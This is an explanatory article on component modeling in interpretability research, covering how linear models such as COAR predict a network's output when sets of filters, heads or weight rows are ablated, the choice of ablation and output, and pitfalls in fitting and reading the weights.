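# Component Modeling: Predicting How a Model's Output Changes When Its Parts Are Removed

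## What component modeling asks, and two meanings of component attribution

Component modeling is a task in machine learning interpretability, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs. The task is to predict what a model would output on a given example if someone switched off some of its parts. These parts, or components, are pieces of the network such as the filters of an image classifier (small pattern detectors that slide across the picture) or the attention heads of a language model (units that carry information from one position in a text to another). A component model is a much simpler function that estimates the output for any choice of parts, so that nobody has to switch them off and run the network. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) named and formally defined the task in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*.

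Much earlier work on components looked for individual parts with a recognisable role, such as filters that respond to curves or neurons that seem to store a fact. Shah and colleagues instead asked how changes to components "collectively change individual model predictions". Their question is about the combined effect of a set of parts on the model's output for a single input, such as one photograph or sentence, and the answer may differ for another input.

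### From a network to a function of zeros and ones

A trained model is a series of arithmetic steps, which one can draw as a computation graph. Each node of the graph takes in numbers, transforms them and passes the result on. Some nodes contain parameters, the numbers set by training, and these nodes are the components. The simplest case is a linear model with $d$ inputs, which multiplies each input by its own parameter and adds up the products. It has $d$ components, one for each multiplication. For larger networks, there are several valid ways to draw the graph. Researchers can divide a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, into attention blocks, single attention heads or individual parameters, depending on what they want to study. In one experiment, Shah and colleagues treated every convolution filter of a small image classifier, a ResNet-18, as a component, which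 gave 2,306 components.

Component modeling also needs an output function, $f_M(z)$, which gives a single number for how the model $M$ does on an example $z$, where $z$ is an input together with its correct label. This number could be a loss, but for classifiers Shah and colleagues mostly use the correct-class margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. A logit is the raw score that a classifier gives to a class before it turns the scores into probabilities. If a photograph of a cat gets a logit of 7.1 for "cat" and the highest logit among the wrong classes is 5.0 for "dog", the margin is 2.1. The margin is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size shows how much the gap between the two logits must change before the answer flips.

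Ablating a component means overriding it, for example by setting its parameters to zero or adding random noise to them. For any subset $C'$ of the set $C$ of all $N$ components, the component counterfactual $f_M(z, C')$ is the value of the output function on $z$ after everything in $C'$ has been ablated. If $C'$ is empty, this is the ordinary output. Shah and colleagues point out that "switched off" is a slightly misleading phrase. Zeroing a filter does not remove it from the graph, and the later layers still run on activations that the intact network would not have produced. The counterfactual therefore describes this network with some parts overridden in a particular way, not the network that training would have produced without those parts.

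Any choice of $C'$ can be written as a list of $N$ digits, with a 0 for each ablated component and a 1 for each one kept. Shah and colleagues call this list the ablation vector and write it $\mathbf{0}_{C'}$. Their first definition then reads: a component model for the example $z$ is a function

$$g^{(z)} : \{0,1\}^N \to \mathbb{R}$$

that maps the ablation vector of any subset $C'$ to an estimate of $f_M(z, C')$. In words, it takes a list of which components remain and returns a guess at the output. The definition puts no limit on the form of $g$. It could be a sum, a decision tree or another neural network, though the point of the exercise is that it should be simple enough for a person to read.

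### Why the network itself is not the answer

The obvious choice for $g$ is the model's own computation graph, which is always correct because it fully specifies how the components combine to produce the output. A researcher can find the effect of any ablation by carrying it out. Shah and colleagues call this answer "correct but not satisfying". It doesn't make the network any easier to understand, and the researcher still has to run the network again for every set of components.

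Running it for every set in advance and storing the results in a table does not help either, because $N$ components have $2^N$ subsets. For the 2,306 filters of the ResNet-18, the number of subsets has 695 digits, and the table would cover only a single photograph. There is also no general way to fill in most of the table from a few entries. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) study the same kind of function, with pieces of the input in place of components. They note that learning it is exponentially hard without assumptions about its structure. Every usable component model therefore assumes something about how the effects of components combine, and its accuracy depends on how well that assumption holds.

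A table of single ablations has only $N$ entries, but it does not determine the effect of ablating several components together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a 2026 paper whose components are learned parts of a language model's weights, describes two components that can be ablated together without changing the output, although ablating either one alone does change it. The paper suggests that the two may push the output in opposite directions and cancel. In other cases, two components each suffice for the same job, so ablating either one changes nothing but ablating both does damage. Adding the single effects gives the right answer for the pair in the first case, but in the second it gives zero, which is wrong. Predicting the effect of ablating a set from single effects therefore requires a rule for combining them, and no rule is reliable in every network.

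### The linear case

The rule that Shah and colleagues study is addition. Their second definition gives each component $c_i$ a weight $w_i^{(z)}$, adds a constant $b^{(z)}$, and approximates the component counterfactual by

$$f_M(z, C') \approx g^{(z)}(\mathbf{0}_{C'}) = \mathbf{0}_{C'}^{\top} w^{(z)} + b^{(z)}.$$

The product on the right multiplies each weight by the matching 0 or 1 and adds the results, so it equals the sum of the remaining components' weights. They call the weights and constant together a component attribution for $z$.

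Suppose, as a made-up example, that a classifier has three components, and that for some photograph the linear model has a constant of −1.0 and weights of 2.5, 1.0 and −0.5. The output function is the correct-class margin. With all three components in place, the estimated margin is 2.0, a correct classification. Without the first component it is −0.5, so the linear model predicts that the classifier will get the photograph wrong. Without the third it rises to 2.5, because that component lowers the margin. Without the second and third it is 1.5. The constant and three weights are enough to estimate the margin for all eight subsets of components, and the same construction for the ResNet-18 needs 2,307 numbers.

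Each weight in this formula is how much keeping a component adds to the estimate, so ablating component $i$ changes the estimate by $-w_i$. Shah and colleagues at one point describe the coefficient as an estimate of how the output would change under ablation, which is right about the size but, taken literally, wrong about the sign. The constant is the estimate for a network with every component ablated. That is far from any state one would normally measure, so the constant is better treated as part of the fit than as a finding about the network.

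There is no theoretical reason to expect addition to work, because networks are full of non-linear steps in which the effect of one part depends on others. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the linear form is misspecified, meaning that it cannot be exactly true. They justify it empirically: they fit the weights by regression on the measured results of many random ablations, then check the predictions on ablations that were not used in the regression.

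### What a component model is for

The most direct use of a component attribution is as a compact account of one prediction. The reader gets a list of how much each part raised or lowered the output on a given photograph, instead of a graph with thousands of interacting nodes. Compactness alone is easy to achieve, since a list of random numbers is also compact.

The list has some authority because it can be tested. A component model predicts a number for every subset, and a researcher can ablate a subset, run the network and compare. Shah and colleagues motivate the task by saying that someone who understands how the components shape a prediction should be able to estimate how it would change without some of them. In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) apply the same standard, which they call faithfulness, judging attributions by how accurately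 they predict the model's output on unseen ablations. They also stress that each ablation requires a run of the model, so a good method reaches a given accuracy with as few ablations as possible.

A component model can also guide interventions. Because it estimates the output for any set of ablated parts, it can be used to search for a set whose removal would produce a desired output, such as correcting an error on one image with little change on others. Shah and colleagues treat model editing as this inverse problem. There are too many subsets to run the network on each one, but a linear component model makes the search nearly trivial, since the components whose removal should raise the output most are those with the most negative weights.

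### Two meanings of component attribution

In the vocabulary of the 2024 paper, then, component modeling is the general task and component attribution is its linear special case. Many other authors use "component attribution" for something much broader. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it as the study of the role that internal components play in a model's output, with a score for each component. Their survey puts under this heading:

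- methods that disturb a component and measure the effect, such as causal tracing, which corrupts a run of the model and then restores single activations to see how much of the output comes back;
- methods that use gradients to approximate such effects cheaply;
- methods that learn a mask over the network's weights;
- linear approximation, where the only entry is COAR, the regression procedure of Shah and colleagues.

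Shah and colleagues treat component attribution as part of component modeling, while Zhang and colleagues treat the fitted linear component model as one of several techniques for component attribution. Confusingly, both papers also use the letter $g$. Shah and colleagues use it for a function that maps a set of components to an estimated output, and Zhang and colleagues use it for one that assigns scores to components. Their definition doesn't require these scores to add up to a prediction.

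Recent work mostly follows the broad usage. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) includes a component attribution experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. Each method ranks all attention heads and neurons by score, and the experimenters then ablate or restore the top-ranked ones step by step and record how the model's confidence changes. This procedure tests only the ranking, so multiplying every score by ten would not change the result, whereas a component model with weights ten times too large would make predictions of the wrong size.

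In *ProxySPEX*, Butler and colleagues call their case study on the attention heads of the same Llama model "model component attribution". Their method fits decision trees to the results of ablations and extracts the combinations of parts that matter. By the 2024 paper's definitions, this is component modeling but not component attribution, because the fitted function is not linear.

How component modeling relates to component attribution depends on which sense of "attribution" is meant. In the narrow sense, attribution is the special case of component modeling in which the simple function must be a weighted sum. In the broad sense, attribution is any scoring method meant to find which parts matter most for a behaviour, whereas a component model is meant to predict the output when a given set of parts is removed. "Linear component model" and "scoring method" are safer names because their meanings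 don't change from paper to paper.

### Predicting interventions without describing the algorithm

A component model that passes its tests supports a limited causal claim. Its weights come from interventions on the network rather than from correlations, and it can predict the effects of further interventions of the same sort. It does not show what the components compute. Two classifiers could agree on every component counterfactual for a photograph of a car even if one's filters respond to wheels and the other's to windows. Butler and colleagues draw a similar line for inputs. They separate the question "what combinations of inputs matter?" from the question of how the model computes with them, and regard answering the first as groundwork for the second.

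*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a more general way to put this. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, and the paper collects cases in which interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes treating every explanation as a surrogate model, specified by the causal questions it should answer, the forms it may take and the way its errors are measured. Component modeling fits this scheme with almost no adjustment. The questions concern the output when a subset of components is ablated, the permitted forms are, for example, linear functions, and the error is the gap between the estimated and measured outputs. Under this scheme, a component model of a randomly initialised network could be good if it predicted the results of ablations, even though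 such a network has learned no algorithm. Reporting the component model's weights as the discovery of a mechanism would be a mistake, an instance of what the paper calls a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made.

The same distinction matters when a network compensates for damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes how later components adjust after an ablation, which partly preserves the behaviour and makes the ablated part look less important than it was. This is a serious source of error for someone who wants to know what that part does in the intact network. A component model, however, should account for the compensation, because its task is to predict the damaged network's output.

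## Choosing the components, the ablation and the output

A researcher first has to choose what counts as a component, what to replace an ablated component with, and which number to record as the output. These choices define the function $f_M(z, C')$ that the component model has to predict. Two researchers who choose differently are modeling different functions, so there is no reason to expect the weights of their component models to agree.

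### How finely to divide the network

Shah and colleagues used components of different sizes. In two image classifiers, the ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, the components were filters, 2,306 in the first and 22,720 in the second. In ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images, each of the 82,944 components was one row of a weight matrix, and each row holds the weights used to compute one number in a layer's output. Phi-2, a language model, has more than half a million such rows, so the researchers grouped them into blocks of ten, which gave 55,552 components.

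Dividing a model into smaller parts requires more measurements, because there are more weights to estimate. Shah and colleagues ran 50,000 ablations for the ResNet-18 and 200,000 for the ViT-B/16. Smaller parts also tend to have smaller individual effects, which are harder to separate from the effects of the other parts ablated in the same run.

Coarse components take much less computation because there are fewer of them. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) used whole attention heads as components. GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers still use for tests, has 144 heads, while Shah and colleagues divided GPT-2 into 64,512 weight vectors.

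A coarse component gets a single weight for everything inside it, which can hide opposing effects. Suppose half of the rows in a head together raise the margin by 1 and the other half lower it by 1. The head's weight will be close to zero, and a reader may conclude that the head does nothing on this example. A row-level component model could show both effects. But fine components can also be hard to interpret. Shah and colleagues looked for the photographs on which a given filter had its highest weight. For some filters, these photographs showed purple flowers or watch faces, but for others they had no obvious common theme.

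Components can also be parts of the network other than nodes. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) scores several kinds of parts, including the connections between nodes and the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Any of these could serve as components if one can switch off each part separately. The choice of components can change the conclusions. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-tested a published circuit, a small set of parts of GPT-2 small that supposedly suffices for one task. The circuit's score changed when the experimenters ablated the connections outside it instead of the nodes outside it.

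The size of the components should depend on the purpose. Attention heads are small enough to give a rough idea of where a language model does arithmetic. Correcting one misclassified photograph without changing the model's output on others requires smaller components, since ablating a large one will affect many images.

### What to put in a component's place

An ablation has to replace a component's output with some value, because later layers still take that output as input and no value means "absent". *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) makes this point for transformers. Let $a_i(x)$ be the value that component $i$ produces on input $x$. The common options replace $a_i(x)$ as follows.

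| Ablation | New value of the component | Depends on the current input? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | No |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[a_i(X')]$, its average over a reference set of inputs | No |
| Resample | $a_i(X')$, its value on another input drawn at random | No |
| Counterfactual | $a_i(\pi(x))$, its value on an edited version of $x$ | Yes |
| Noise | $a_i(x) + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ random | Yes |
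| Scaling | $\gamma\, a_i(x)$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 | Yes, unless $\gamma = 0$ |
| Optimal constant | $a_i^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}\,[L(M_i(X, a), M(X))]$ | No |

In the last row, $M_i(X, a)$ is the model's output on $X$ with component $i$ fixed at $a$, and the loss $L$ grows as this output moves away from the intact model's output $M(X)$.

Zeroing needs no data and is the easiest to reproduce. Mean ablation keeps the component near its usual level but requires choosing a reference set, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that a circuit's score kept rising as the set used for the mean grew. Resampling inserts a value that the component produces on a different input. It also makes the component counterfactual random, so a component model can only predict the average counterfactual unless the experimenter fixes which value is drawn. Counterfactual ablation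 needs a matching edited input for every example, which is simple to write for templated sentences about named people but hard for most other text.

Intermediate settings are possible too. Arora and colleagues mix a component's own value with its value on a second input $s$, using a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha\, a_i + (1 - \alpha)\, a_i(s).$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the component is unchanged, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is fully replaced. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* uses a similar scale to argue that zero, mean and resample ablation disturb a component by different amounts that depend on the data and that the experimenter doesn't control.

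*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced the optimal constant. The paper distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's value can hurt a model. In deletion, the model loses the information the component carried about the input. In spoofing, the replacement gives later layers false information, so they treat the input as a different one or receive a contradictory mixture that never occurred in training. The harm from deletion shows how much the model needs the component, and spoofing inflates that estimate.

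Li and Janson's remedy is to search, by gradient descent, for the constant that gives the lowest average loss. No other replacement that ignores the current input can do better. Any such method draws its replacement from some distribution, which may be a single point such as zero. Its expected loss is therefore an average of the losses that different constants would give, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. Since all these methods delete the same information, they attribute any loss above that of the optimal constant to spoofing.

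The excess was large in a test of GPT-2 small on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives something away. The model should complete these sentences with "John". For the median component, the damage under the optimal constant was 11.1 per cent of the damage under zeroing, 33.0 per cent of that under mean ablation and 17.7 per cent of that under resampling. Zeroing therefore made the median component look about nine times as important as the optimal constant did.

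This is a good argument against treating the effect of zeroing a component as a measure of its importance, but a weaker one for using optimal constants in a component model. The constants depend on the task and the loss, and the constant that does the least harm when one component is ablated may not do so when a thousand others are ablated with it. Someone who plans to edit a network by zeroing some of its filters also needs a component model that predicts the effects of zeroing, including spoofing.

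### Overriding weights or overriding activations

The formulas above replace activations, the numbers that a component produces while the network runs. Shah and colleagues instead change the parameters, setting all the weights in a filter or row to zero. For a simple linear step, this has the same effect as replacing the activation with zero, since weights and a bias of zero produce an output of zero. The effects can differ in a larger unit. In a standard ResNet, a normalisation step after each convolution subtracts a stored average and adds a learned constant, so the output is still a fixed and usually non-zero number when all the filter's weights are zero.

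A weight override is also the same for every input, so it cannot be used for resampling or counterfactual replacement, which need a new value for each example. But it produces an ordinary network that one can save and use, which suits a component model intended for editing.

The choice of replacement value may matter less for weights than for activations, because the weights in a matrix tend to average near zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared zeroing damaged weights with setting them to the mean of the whole matrix. The typical shift in the language model's output distribution differed between the two methods by 0.008 on a base-ten logarithmic scale, or about 2 per cent. The difference from zeroing was 0.070 with row means and 0.190 with column means, and the generated text varied more.

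### The objection that ablation takes the network somewhere unfamiliar

Every option in the table can put the later layers in a state that no real input would produce, even when each replacement value is ordinary on its own. The measured effect then mixes the component's contribution with the later layers' response to that unrealistic state.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) separates harmless divergences from pernicious ones. A divergence is harmless if it lies in directions that later layers ignore, and pernicious if it activates pathways that are dormant in normal use, because the experimenter then sees a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use. The paper offers a partial remedy, a training loss that keeps altered activations closer to natural ones, but tests it only in simple settings and has no general way to recognise the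 pernicious cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that recognising them is difficult because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason, so there are no known answers to check a detector against.

Shah and colleagues reply that component attribution aims to predict the change in output that this shift causes. That answers the objection for prediction, but it doesn't justify reading the weights as a description of the undamaged network, because weights estimated by zeroing components describe the effects of zeroing them.

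A second reply is to try several ablations and check which findings hold under all of them. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and measured their effects on factual recall. The same group had the largest effect under zeroing, mean ablation and swapping in values from another input, although the sizes of the effects differed. *Through the Looking Glass* found that agreement between ablations depended on the test. When it removed the components it had identified as responsible for a prediction, the three common replacements gave similar results, at 81 per cent for zero, 74 for mean and 75 for resample. When it kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases with zeros, 5 per cent with means and 3 per cent with resampled values. The higher figure for zeroing is misleading, because zeroing also deletes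 the components that were pushing against the answer.

Different ablations are therefore more likely to give similar results when most of the network is intact. Component models are an intermediate case. Shah and colleagues ablated 5 per cent of the ResNet-50 at a time, which left most of it running but still overrode more than 1,100 filters.

They also tested a milder ablation on the ResNet-18, multiplying each chosen component's activations by 0.5 instead of setting them to zero. This changed the network's outputs less, and the fitted component models predicted those outputs well, with an average correlation between predicted and measured outputs above 0.75 for most ablation fractions between 1 and 40 per cent. The weights of these models pointed in nearly the same direction as those from zeroing, and the models could also predict the effects of zeroing.

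This is reassuring, but halving only moves a component part of the way to zero, so the test doesn't show that mean or resample ablation would give similar weights. Both measures of agreement also ignore scale. If halving a component had exactly half the effect of zeroing it, the correlation would be perfect even though every predicted change was half the true size.

### Which number to record

For a classifier, the correct-class margin is useful because it can change even when the answer doesn't. An ablation that lowers it from 2.1 to 0.2 on the cat photograph has a large measured effect, although the answer is still "cat". One drawback is that removing parts can change the strongest wrong class from "dog" to "fox", and the margin is then computed from a different logit.

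A single logit avoids this and suits tasks where several labels can be true at once. For a ResNet-50 that classifies chest X-rays, Shah and colleagues recorded only the logit for an enlarged heart. Their linear component models' predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the measured logits when 5 per cent of the components were ablated. However, a single logit can fall without any change in the model's decision, because it does not measure whether the logits for competing answers moved as well.

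Text needs a further step because a language model predicts a new token, a word or piece of a word, at every position. For GPT-2 on short children's stories, Shah and colleagues treated each token as a classification over the whole vocabulary and averaged the margins over the story. This gives one number per story but hides which words changed. Phi-2 answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, so the ordinary margin between "yes" and "no" was enough.

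Averaging an unbounded output can be misleading. Arora and colleagues point out that a score based on logit differences can rise far above the intact model's level in some ablated networks and so hide poor results in others. They add a measure that counts only how often the right answer still beats the wrong one, but acknowledge that such counts miss partial effects too small to change the answer.

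Task accuracy has the same weakness to a greater degree. Bair and colleagues use it because they want to locate a capability, such as mathematics, rather than explain a single output. On their 100-problem sample, accuracy can only change in steps of one percentage point. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) ablated attention heads in reasoning models and scored the models on a 30-problem mathematics competition, where each step is 3.3 points. Differences of a few problems on such a test are weak evidence about any head. One reported fall, from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent, was a single problem. In a larger model, ablating the supposed reasoning heads raised the score from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent, or four problems.

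### A study of what can go wrong with one head

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) examined these problems in GPT-2 small. The main task was copying. Each prompt listed four random words and then repeated the first three, and the model had to predict the fourth. Huang made 200 of these examples and used half to select heads and half to test them. The comparison task was 200 simple additions. She measured how much zeroing each of the 144 heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer.

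Accuracy alone would have been nearly useless. GPT-2 small got none of the additions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It got 99.5 per cent of the copying examples right, but with an average log-probability of −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44 per cent for the correct word. Ablating a head could therefore change the model's confidence considerably without making any answer wrong. Log-probability changed under ablation on both tasks.

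The most striking result concerns where in the code the zero goes. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard formula for an attention block with $h$ heads:

$$\text{output} = \text{Concat}(\text{head}_1, \ldots, \text{head}_h)\, W^O.$$

The attention block concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by the output projection $W^O$, which mixes them. Zeroing a head's slice of numbers before this multiplication ablates that head. After the multiplication, every number can contain something from every head, so zeroing a slice of the same width removes a bit of all of them. The code still runs without an error and returns a plausible-looking effect for "head 7".

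Huang found this mistake in an existing implementation and compared it with the correct version. The two sets of 144 head effects were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.057$), and they had none of their five most important heads in common. For DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five heads again did not overlap.

Checking predictions on held-out ablations might not catch such an error. If the same faulty code produces both the fitting and test data, a component model can predict the test results well and still assign its weights to the wrong components.

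Using the correct intervention, Huang compared the top five heads with 1,000 random sets of five, and with 1,000 sets that excluded the top five but had the same number of heads from each layer. On the held-out copying examples, zeroing one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average. The average drop was 0.029 for the random sets and 0.051 for the layer-matched sets, and no control set reached 0.412. So the effect of these heads is real and repeatable, at least for this model and this ablation method.

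It is unclear whether these heads are specific to copying. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by 0.139, but about 8 per cent of the random sets had a gap at least as large. In a larger repeat with 500 examples per task, that share rose to 27 per cent. Removing these heads may disrupt GPT-2 small in general, which is plausible because four of the five are in its first two layers. Huang used only zeroing, tested two closely related models, and ablated heads one at a time, so the study did not measure the effect of removing all five together.

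### Checks to run before measuring

Most of these errors are cheap to find before the first large batch of ablations and expensive to find afterwards.

- Test the intervention itself on a small network. Huang's code confirms that it zeroes the requested slice, leaves every other number at that point unchanged, and restores the original output exactly once someone removes it.
- Check the direction of the coding. Bair and colleagues write 1 for an ablated head, the reverse of the ablation vector, so in their scheme a useful head gets a negative weight.
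- Run the intact model on the chosen examples. If its accuracy is close to 0 or 100 per cent, record a margin or a log-probability instead.
- Ablate some random sets and see how much of the model is left. Shah and colleagues look at the accuracy of the ablated networks and at how well their outputs still correlate with the original ones. Their ResNets suffered more from zeroing than their ViT did, so a setting that works for one architecture may wreck another.
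- Repeat a sample of the measurements with a second ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reran its main experiments with mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value for a component.
- Set aside test examples and decide on the control sets before looking at any component's effect.

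## Fitting a linear component model and testing its predictions

Once a researcher has chosen the components, the ablation and the output function, fitting a linear component model is an ordinary regression problem. Shah and colleagues proposed a procedure for it in 2024 called COAR ("component attribution via regression"). COAR only requires the ability to override components and run the model. Because it uses no gradients, it also applies to models such as random forests.

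### The procedure

For one example $z$, such as a photograph with its label, COAR works as follows.

1. Choose an ablation fraction $\alpha$ and a number of measurements $m$.
2. Draw a set $C_1$ of exactly $\alpha N$ components at random, with every set of that size equally likely.
3. Ablate the set, run the model on $z$ and record the output $f_M(z, C_1)$.
4. Restore the model and repeat with a new random set, until there are $m$ pairs of a set and an output.
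5. Write each set as its ablation vector of zeros and ones, and find the weights and constant that minimise the total squared error:

$$(w^{(z)}, b^{(z)}) = \arg\min_{w,\,b} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left( b + \mathbf{0}_{C_i}^{\top} w - f_M(z, C_i) \right)^2 .$$

The expression in brackets is the linear model's estimate for set $C_i$ minus the measured output. Squaring it penalises large errors much more than small ones.

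Choosing the ablated components at random makes it possible to estimate each one's effect even though hundreds are removed at once. If 5 per cent of the ResNet-50's filters are ablated in each of 100,000 runs, any given filter is missing from about 5,000 runs and present in about 95,000. The other ablated filters vary from run to run, so their effects roughly balance out between the two groups, and the difference between the groups' average outputs is a crude estimate of the filter's weight. Regression improves this estimate by accounting for which other filters were missing in each run.

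The weights are specific to one image, so each new image needs its own regression. The same ablated networks can be reused, however, by running each one on every image of interest before restoring its filters. *Decomposing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, the group's blog post on the method, reports fitting a separate set of weights for each of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. With 100,000 ablated networks, this requires five billion single-image evaluations. A GPU that processed 2,500 images a second would take about 23 days, though the work is easy to divide among many GPUs. A single image requires only 100,000 evaluations, but GPUs are much less efficient when each ablated network processes only one image.

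### How many components to ablate at once

If the ablation fraction is small, each measurement carries information about few components. Ablating 1 per cent of the ResNet-50's filters instead of 5 per cent would remove each filter in about 1,000 of the 100,000 runs, rather than 5,000. But if the fraction is large, the network may be so damaged that, in the paper's words, it is "no longer representative of the original model". If a classifier can no longer recognise cats at all, its output gives no useful evidence about which filters helped it recognise them.

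Shah and colleagues chose what fraction of components to ablate by checking the accuracy and outputs of the ablated networks. Zeroing 15 per cent of the components greatly reduced the ResNets' accuracy but not the vision transformer's, while zeroing 1 per cent had little effect on accuracy. They settled on 10 per cent for the ResNet-18, which classifies small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, 5 per cent for the two ImageNet models, and 2.5 per cent for the language models. These settings are reasonable rather than optimal, and they describe the measures used to choose them as heuristic.

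The fraction of components ablated also matters because it changes what the weights mean. In the earlier example, either of two components suffices for the same job. Let the output be 1 if at least one of them remains and 0 if both are gone, and suppose that an experimenter ablates each component independently with probability $\alpha$. Keeping one component raises the output by 1 if the other is missing, which happens with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise has no effect. With enough measurements, the regression weight of each component is therefore $\alpha$, which is 0.05 if the experimenter ablates 5 per cent of components and 0.5 if they ablate half. Each weight is an average of the component's effect over a different mix of ablations, so neither is its true importance.

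*Datamodel-Based Data Selection for Nonlinear Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2025), a control engineering paper, fits the same kind of linear function to decide which recorded data a controller should use. It finds that when items are sampled independently, each coefficient is the average effect of switching one item on or off, taken over all configurations of the others and weighted by how likely each configuration is. The coefficient therefore generally depends on the probability of including an item, so reports of COAR weights should state the ablation fraction used.

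An experiment on the ResNet-50 fits this account. Shah and colleagues fitted one set of component models with 5 per cent of the filters removed and another with 10 per cent removed, then tested both at a range of fractions. The 5 per cent models predicted better when few filters were removed, and the 10 per cent models predicted better when many were. Researchers who know how much of the network they plan to remove should therefore fit the component model on removals of a similar size.

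### How many measurements

The unknowns in the regression are the weights and the constant. The number of measurements per unknown varied widely among the models Shah and colleagues studied.

| Model | Components | Ablated each time | Measurements | Measurements per unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 231 (10%) | 50,000 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 1,136 (5%) | 100,000 | 4.4 |
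| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 | 4,147 (5%) | 200,000 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 | 64,512 | 1,613 (2.5%) | 200,000 | 3.1 |
| Phi-2 | 55,552 | 1,389 (2.5%) | 100,000 | 1.8 |

(Appendices to the paper give the ResNet-18 as having 2,344 filters and, for one experiment, a fitting fraction of 5 per cent. The number of filters barely alters the ratio, but anyone repeating the work should check both.)

The measurement budgets grow more slowly than the networks, and the ViT has about a ninth as many measurements per unknown as the ResNet-18. Shah and colleagues also tried fitting with a half, a fifth and a tenth of the measurements on the two ResNets, and concluded that using two to five times fewer measurements reduces accuracy only slightly. This is unsurprising for the ResNet-18, which still has more than four measurements per unknown at a fifth of its budget.

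For the ResNet-50, however, the same cut reduces 100,000 measurements to 20,000, fewer than the 22,721 unknowns. Infinitely many choices of weights then reproduce every measurement exactly, so they all have zero squared error. Many of them would predict new ablations very badly.

The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the objective. The lasso, for example, adds

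$$\lambda \sum_{j=1}^{N} |w_j|,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ pushes more of the weights to exactly zero. The objective printed in the COAR paper has no such term, and the paper does not give a value for $\lambda$. But it names the software used for the regressions, a package called fast_l1, and MadryLab's *Fast GPU-Enabled LASSO*, the package's documentation, describes a solver for exactly this penalised problem. The documented example begins with a large $\lambda$ and lowers it over 100 steps to a millionth of its starting value, with separate validation data to check the fit along the way. A user could also set the penalty so low that the result is practically ordinary least squares. The choice of software therefore makes a penalty likely without settling how strong it was.

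The lasso makes individual weights harder to interpret. It tends to keep one of several interchangeable components and give the rest a weight of zero, so a component with zero weight may be redundant with another component rather than irrelevant. It also shrinks the weights it keeps.

### What sets of equal size leave undetermined

COAR ablates the same number of components every time. This has a consequence for the weights that follows from simple algebra and is not one of the paper's findings.

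Let $k = \alpha N$ be the number of ablated components. Every ablation vector then contains exactly $N - k$ ones. Take any weights and constant that fit the data, add the same number $t$ to every weight, and subtract $t(N-k)$ from the constant. For every set $C'$ of size $k$,

$$\big(b - t(N-k)\big) + \sum_{i \notin C'} (w_i + t) \;=\; b + \sum_{i \notin C'} w_i ,$$

because the sum on the left has $N-k$ terms and so gains exactly what the constant lost. All the estimates stay the same, and so does the squared error. The data cannot tell the two versions apart, however many measurements there are.

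The made-up three-component classifier from earlier had a constant of −1.0 and weights of 2.5, 1.0 and −0.5. If the experimenter always ablates exactly one component, the estimated margins are −0.5 without the first, 1.0 without the second and 2.5 without the third. Adding 1 to each weight and lowering the constant by 2 gives weights of 3.5, 2.0 and 0.5 and a constant of −3.0, but the three estimates stay the same. The third component now appears to raise the margin instead of lowering it, and the estimate for the intact network rises from 2.0 to 3.0.

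Enough measurements determine the difference between any two weights. With sets of a fixed size, $w_i - w_j$ is the average change in output from keeping component $i$ and ablating $j$ instead of the other way round. The order of the components, such as a list of the ten most helpful filters for a photograph, therefore does not depend on $t$. The sign of a weight does depend on $t$, as does whether the weight is zero, so a zero weight does not show that a component has no effect.

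The estimates also become unreliable when the number of ablated components changes. For a set of size $k'$, adding $t to every weight changes the estimate by $t(k - k')$. In the ResNet-50, where $k$ is 1,136, adding only 0.001 to every weight changes the estimate for the intact network by more than 1.1, which on a margin is easily enough to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

A penalty removes the ambiguity by convention, without using any evidence about the network. The lasso picks the value of $t$ that minimises the sum of the absolute weights, which sets the median weight to zero. Penalising squared weights would set the mean weight to zero instead. If most filters help a little on a given photograph, the lasso will still put the median weight at zero, making the less helpful half of the filters look harmful or irrelevant.

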